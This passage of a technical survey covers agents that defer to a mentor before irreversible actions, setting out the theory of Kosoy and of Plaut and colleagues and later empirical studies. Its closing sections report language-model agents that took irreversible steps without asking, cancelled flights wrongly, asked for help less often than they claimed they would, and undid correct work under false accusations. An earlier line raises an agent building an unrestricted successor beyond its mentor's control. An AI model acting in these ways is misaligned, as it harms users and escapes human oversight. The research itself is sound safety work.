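Greater protection may require the agent to defer more often. Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles both the required *L* and the upper limit on how many times the agent may have to defer for safety. With *L* = 1,000, a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting probability of one in a thousand for the true environment, that limit is about 69,000 steps. For an event that takes ten more bits to describe, it is about 71 million.

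The new agent is not computable, and it too avoids harmless novelties. It may never complete a task that requires doing something better than any mentor has done it. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that mentors have to avoid disaster even when they take over a situation that another policy created, as in the coin example. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

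## Learners that ask for help before an irreversible step

The idealised agents that defer to a mentor consider every computable environment, so nobody can run them. In more restricted settings, an agent with a mentor can have a regret bound that includes everything it loses in a trap. An agent without a mentor cannot have such a bound, because of the symmetric trap. Kosoy proved a bound for agents with a mentor in 2019 for a finite list of possible worlds, and Plaut and colleagues proved one in 2025 for worlds with infinitely many states.

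### Delegating any action that might be a trap

Kosoy's method is called delegative reinforcement learning. In every round, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor (Kosoy says "advisor") acts in its place, and the agent sees both the action and the result. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

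1. At the start of each interval of a fixed length, the agent draws one hypothesis by Thompson sampling and plans as if it were true.
2. Before each planned action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers. If the mentor would never take that action under even one of them, the agent delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities using what it has observed.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates if there are none.

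The guarantee requires that the mentor never take an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state the mentor have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A rather poor mentor can meet both conditions. For example, someone who pulls the arms of slot machines at random meets them, because no arm is a trap.

### Three buttons

Suppose a machine has three buttons, and the agent considers three worlds equally likely. The table shows the reward for pressing each button in each world. A wrecked machine gives no further reward.

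| World | Red | Green | Blue | What the mentor presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green world | 0.5 | 1 | wrecks the machine | red 90%, green 10% |
| Blue world | 0.5 | wrecks the machine | 1 | red 90%, blue 10% |
| Red world | 0.5 | wrecks the machine | wrecks the machine | always red |

If the agent draws the red world, it presses red itself, because the mentor might press red in all three worlds. It earns 0.5 and learns nothing. If it draws the green world, it plans to press green, but the mentor would never do that in the other two worlds, so the agent delegates.

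Suppose the green world is the real one. The mentor usually presses red, which is slight evidence for the red world. After ten red presses by the mentor, the agent gives the red world a probability of 59% and the others 20.5% each. Once the mentor presses green, which takes about ten delegations on average, the agent can rule out the other two worlds, and it soon presses green every time. The agent then earns 1 per round, while the mentor alone would average 0.55.

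If the red world is real, the mentor only ever presses red. With a threshold of η = 1%, the agent discards the other two worlds after 44 delegations and presses red from then on. Without the threshold, it would never rule them out, and would delegate again whenever it drew one of them. The threshold lets the agent ignore remote possibilities, much as β does for Cohen and Hutter's pessimist.

The agent may also discard the true hypothesis. In the green world, there is a 1% chance that the mentor presses red 44 times in a row, after which the agent permanently settles for 0.5 per round. In other problems, the same error could lead it into a trap. Kosoy shows that the average chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η times the number of other hypotheses, or 2% here.

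### How often the agent has to ask

The agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses leave some doubt about what the mentor would do, so it can expect to learn something from watching the mentor. Since it starts with limited uncertainty, it can delegate only a limited number of times. For *N* hypotheses, the expected number of delegations is at most ln *N* / (ηε), up to a constant factor. With ε = 5%, this bound is about 2,200 delegations for the three buttons, far more than the agent needs.

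Kosoy states the main result in terms of the discount factor γ. An agent with γ = 0.9999 effectively plans about 10,000 steps ahead, or 1/(1 − γ). If the designer adjusts η and the length of the intervals to suit γ, then as γ approaches 1:

- the average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4);
- the number of delegations grows no faster than (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with a probability that also shrinks to zero.

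When the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, the bound on its regret per step is ten times smaller, and it may need ten times as many delegations.

The regret bound is loose in absolute terms, and it includes a constant that Kosoy does not calculate. If that constant is 1, the bound for the three buttons gives no useful guarantee until the agent plans at least 18,000 steps ahead, and bringing the guaranteed regret below 0.1 per step takes at least 180 million steps. The bound also grows somewhat faster than the number of hypotheses.

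### Learning from similar states

Kosoy's proof assumes a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the real world an agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. They represent each state as a point in *n*-dimensional space, with one dimension for each feature, and measure similarity by distance.

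Their main assumption, local generalization, limits how much can go wrong when the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the chance that action *a* avoids a catastrophe in state *s*, and let π(*s*) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two states *s* and *s*′,

|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L* · distance(*s*, *s*′),

where *L* is a fixed number.

Suppose a medical program has seen a doctor decide what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and now faces a spot of 3.1 mm. If *L* is 0.2 per millimetre, copying the decision changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points. The local generalization assumption fails if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues respond that a better description of the two spots would then place them far apart. The agent needs neither *L* nor this description, but it must be able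 to determine how far its current state is from the closest relevant state in which it asked for help. They note that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor follows a fairly simple policy.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

The proof starts with an easy problem and reaches the hard one through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the next.

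In the easy problem, a learner predicts the mentor's action in each state and always finds out afterwards whether it was right. If it knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's, it can make few errors, for example at most 5, however long it runs. In the first reduction, the agent asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps, say one in ten, and learns only from those. The expected number of errors is then at most ten times higher, or 50.

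The second reduction limits the harm from each error. Before the agent follows a prediction, it looks for an earlier state within distance *r* of the current one where it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none, it asks. By local generalization, a wrong prediction then adds at most *L* · *r* to the risk of catastrophe. With *L* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.01, the 50 errors add at most 0.1 in total. A smaller *r* makes the agent safer but requires it to ask in more places. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) established this result for one algorithm, with survival as the only goal.

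The third reduction turns a safety guarantee into a reward guarantee without changing the algorithm. It compares the mentor and the agent when they start in the same state and each act alone. The agent may earn less because it reaches worse states than the mentor, or because it chooses worse actions in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues prove that over *T* steps, these two losses add up to at most *T* + 1 times the bound on the total added risk. If that bound is 1%, the agent loses at most about 1% of the maximum possible reward.

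A robot that never moves can be perfectly safe under some definitions of catastrophe and still earn no reward. But the safety guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. One such definition can count drifting away from the states the mentor would reach as a catastrophe, so the agent can't meet the guarantee by standing still while the mentor would move.

### The effect of dimension

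With suitable settings, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). This is slower than *T*, so the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks less and less often. But the improvement is very slow when states have many features. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Features | Exponent | Share of steps with a question, first million steps | Steps until that share is 10% |
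|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The same figures apply to the average regret per step. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large *n* the bounds are only barely sublinear. This is because covering a space with many dimensions takes many questions, not because of traps. Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent for regret in 2012 in environments where the agent can recover from every mistake. An initial record of the mentor's decisions could reduce the number of questions considerably.

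### What the two agents assume

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | finitely many | infinitely many, with distances between them |
| Knowledge at the start | a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the mentor | a class of policies that includes the mentor's |
| Main computation | updating the probability of every hypothesis | weighing a large set of policies and measuring distances |
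| Mentor | avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally | good or bad |
| Long-run performance | as good as the best policy | at least about as good as the mentor |

Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor because it knows what each outcome is worth. In the green world, it sees the mentor press green once and then presses green every time. Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes rewards, so it cannot look for a better policy than the mentor's. Their result applies to any mentor, but only because they judge the agent against the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into a trap has no regret.

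Unlike an optimist or a pessimist, Plaut and colleagues' agent assumes nothing about an untried action until the mentor has taken it in a similar state. Kosoy's agent has hypotheses about untried actions, but it won't take one while it still holds a hypothesis under which the mentor would refuse. If its observations elsewhere rule out all such hypotheses, it may take an action that nobody has taken before. Both designs rely on an assumption about the mentor instead of one about the action.

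### Asking in time

Experiments on asking for help often allow the agent to ask after the mistake. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots on tasks such as moving a mug around a table, where the robot could not retrieve the mug if it dropped it outside a marked area. Their method, PAINT, trains a neural network to recognise such irreversible states and calls a person when the network classifies the robot's state as irreversible. The person puts everything back and labels some of the recent states. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first one among 25,000 steps with about 15 labels by repeatedly checking the midpoint of the remaining stretch.

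The robot needed 80 resets in the mug task and 124 in a peg-insertion task, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Some earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. The robot received a penalty for irreversible states, so it learned to avoid them and asked for help less often as training went on. But it had to enter such states first, and PAINT can have it act at random there to gather more examples before help arrives. The method greatly reduces supervision when a person can undo the damage, but it does not protect against a first mistake that is permanent.

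An earlier warning does not always help. In one test, Shaik and Venkataraman had a simulated robot arm push a cube near the edge of a table. Given a recoverable state and an unrecoverable one, their detector rated the unrecoverable one as more dangerous about 98% of the time. In the hardest setting, the cube still ended up out of reach in 95% of runs, with or without a safety system that acted on the warnings. Even a system given perfect information about which states were recoverable did no better, because the cube was already sliding and the arm could not get in front of it. In a navigation task, where the robot could still steer away, perfect information prevented every capture.

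Shaik and Venkataraman suggest using the detector to call a person when the robot can't save itself, but the person would have to reach the cube before it fell. Both theorems assume the mentor answers before anything else happens. A Mars rover can wait for an answer from Earth if it is standing still, but not if it is sliding down a slope.

Language models that act through software tools can usually wait before acting, but they don't always do so. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should refuse or ask. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of failures occurred after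 the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output.

### Recognising when to ask

The theorem of Plaut and colleagues relies on a perfect measure of distance, and they describe detecting unfamiliar situations, the practical version of this, as a major open problem. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert. In each of 19 simulated environments, an agent that had mastered its training tasks alone faced unfamiliar ones and could call on an expert for a penalty. No method was consistently the best, and the methods still performed substantially worse than a policy trained directly on the test conditions.

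No detector can tell a dangerous situation from a safe one if the two look exactly alike. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a named person's flight reservation. There may be two reservations under that name, but the search tool shows only the first. They prove that if nothing the agent can look up distinguishes this case from one with a single reservation, any agent is equally likely to act without asking in both. To avoid cancelling the wrong flight, the agent must therefore also ask when there is only one reservation.

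In tests of irreversible actions, three recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, acted without asking in at least 93% of runs when the search results omitted a second match. They never did so when the results listed both matches, or showed one and gave the total as two. A note that other matches might exist also made them stop in most runs, whether or not there was a second match. When the search omits a match, the remedy is a better search tool, because a more cautious agent would have to ask every time.

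Models also seem to ask for help less often in practice than they say they would. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether they would carry out a proposed action. Making the action irreversible lowered the share of cases in which they would go ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. But when the models carried out the tasks themselves, all of them asked less often than they had said they would, and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Three of the models almost perfectly followed explicit written rules about when to ask, which suggests that designers should write down the irreversible actions they can foresee and leave only the others to the model's judgment.

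Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that most leading agents failed confidently without asking. However, a model with 32 billion parameters became better at both asking and completing tasks after training on a score that also penalised needless questions. A simpler option is to let the agent stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), agents that could quit a risky or ambiguous task were substantially safer and only slightly less helpful.

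### When the mentor is wrong

Kosoy's condition requires a mentor who never makes a fatal mistake, and few people could promise that. If a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in every thousand actions, an agent that delegates 44 times has about a 4% chance of disaster from those mistakes. The same mentor would almost certainly cause a disaster if they did all the work for 10,000 steps. An agent that asks for help only rarely therefore limits both the mentor's workload and its own exposure to the mentor's mistakes.

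But a mentor's mistake can also spread. Plaut and colleagues' agent stores the answers it gets in unfamiliar states, and a wrong answer can make the same action seem acceptable in every state within the distance *r*. This is not a failure under their theorem, because the mentor's action is correct by definition.

People can also be wrong about what has already happened. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied language-model agents that damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of a mistake. One remedy blocked deletions and other irreversible steps until the agent cited evidence from the files or the user confirmed the order a second time. This reduced unnecessary corrections by about 72%. Asking for a second confirmation can catch a careless order, but a user who believes the accusation will probably confirm the order again.
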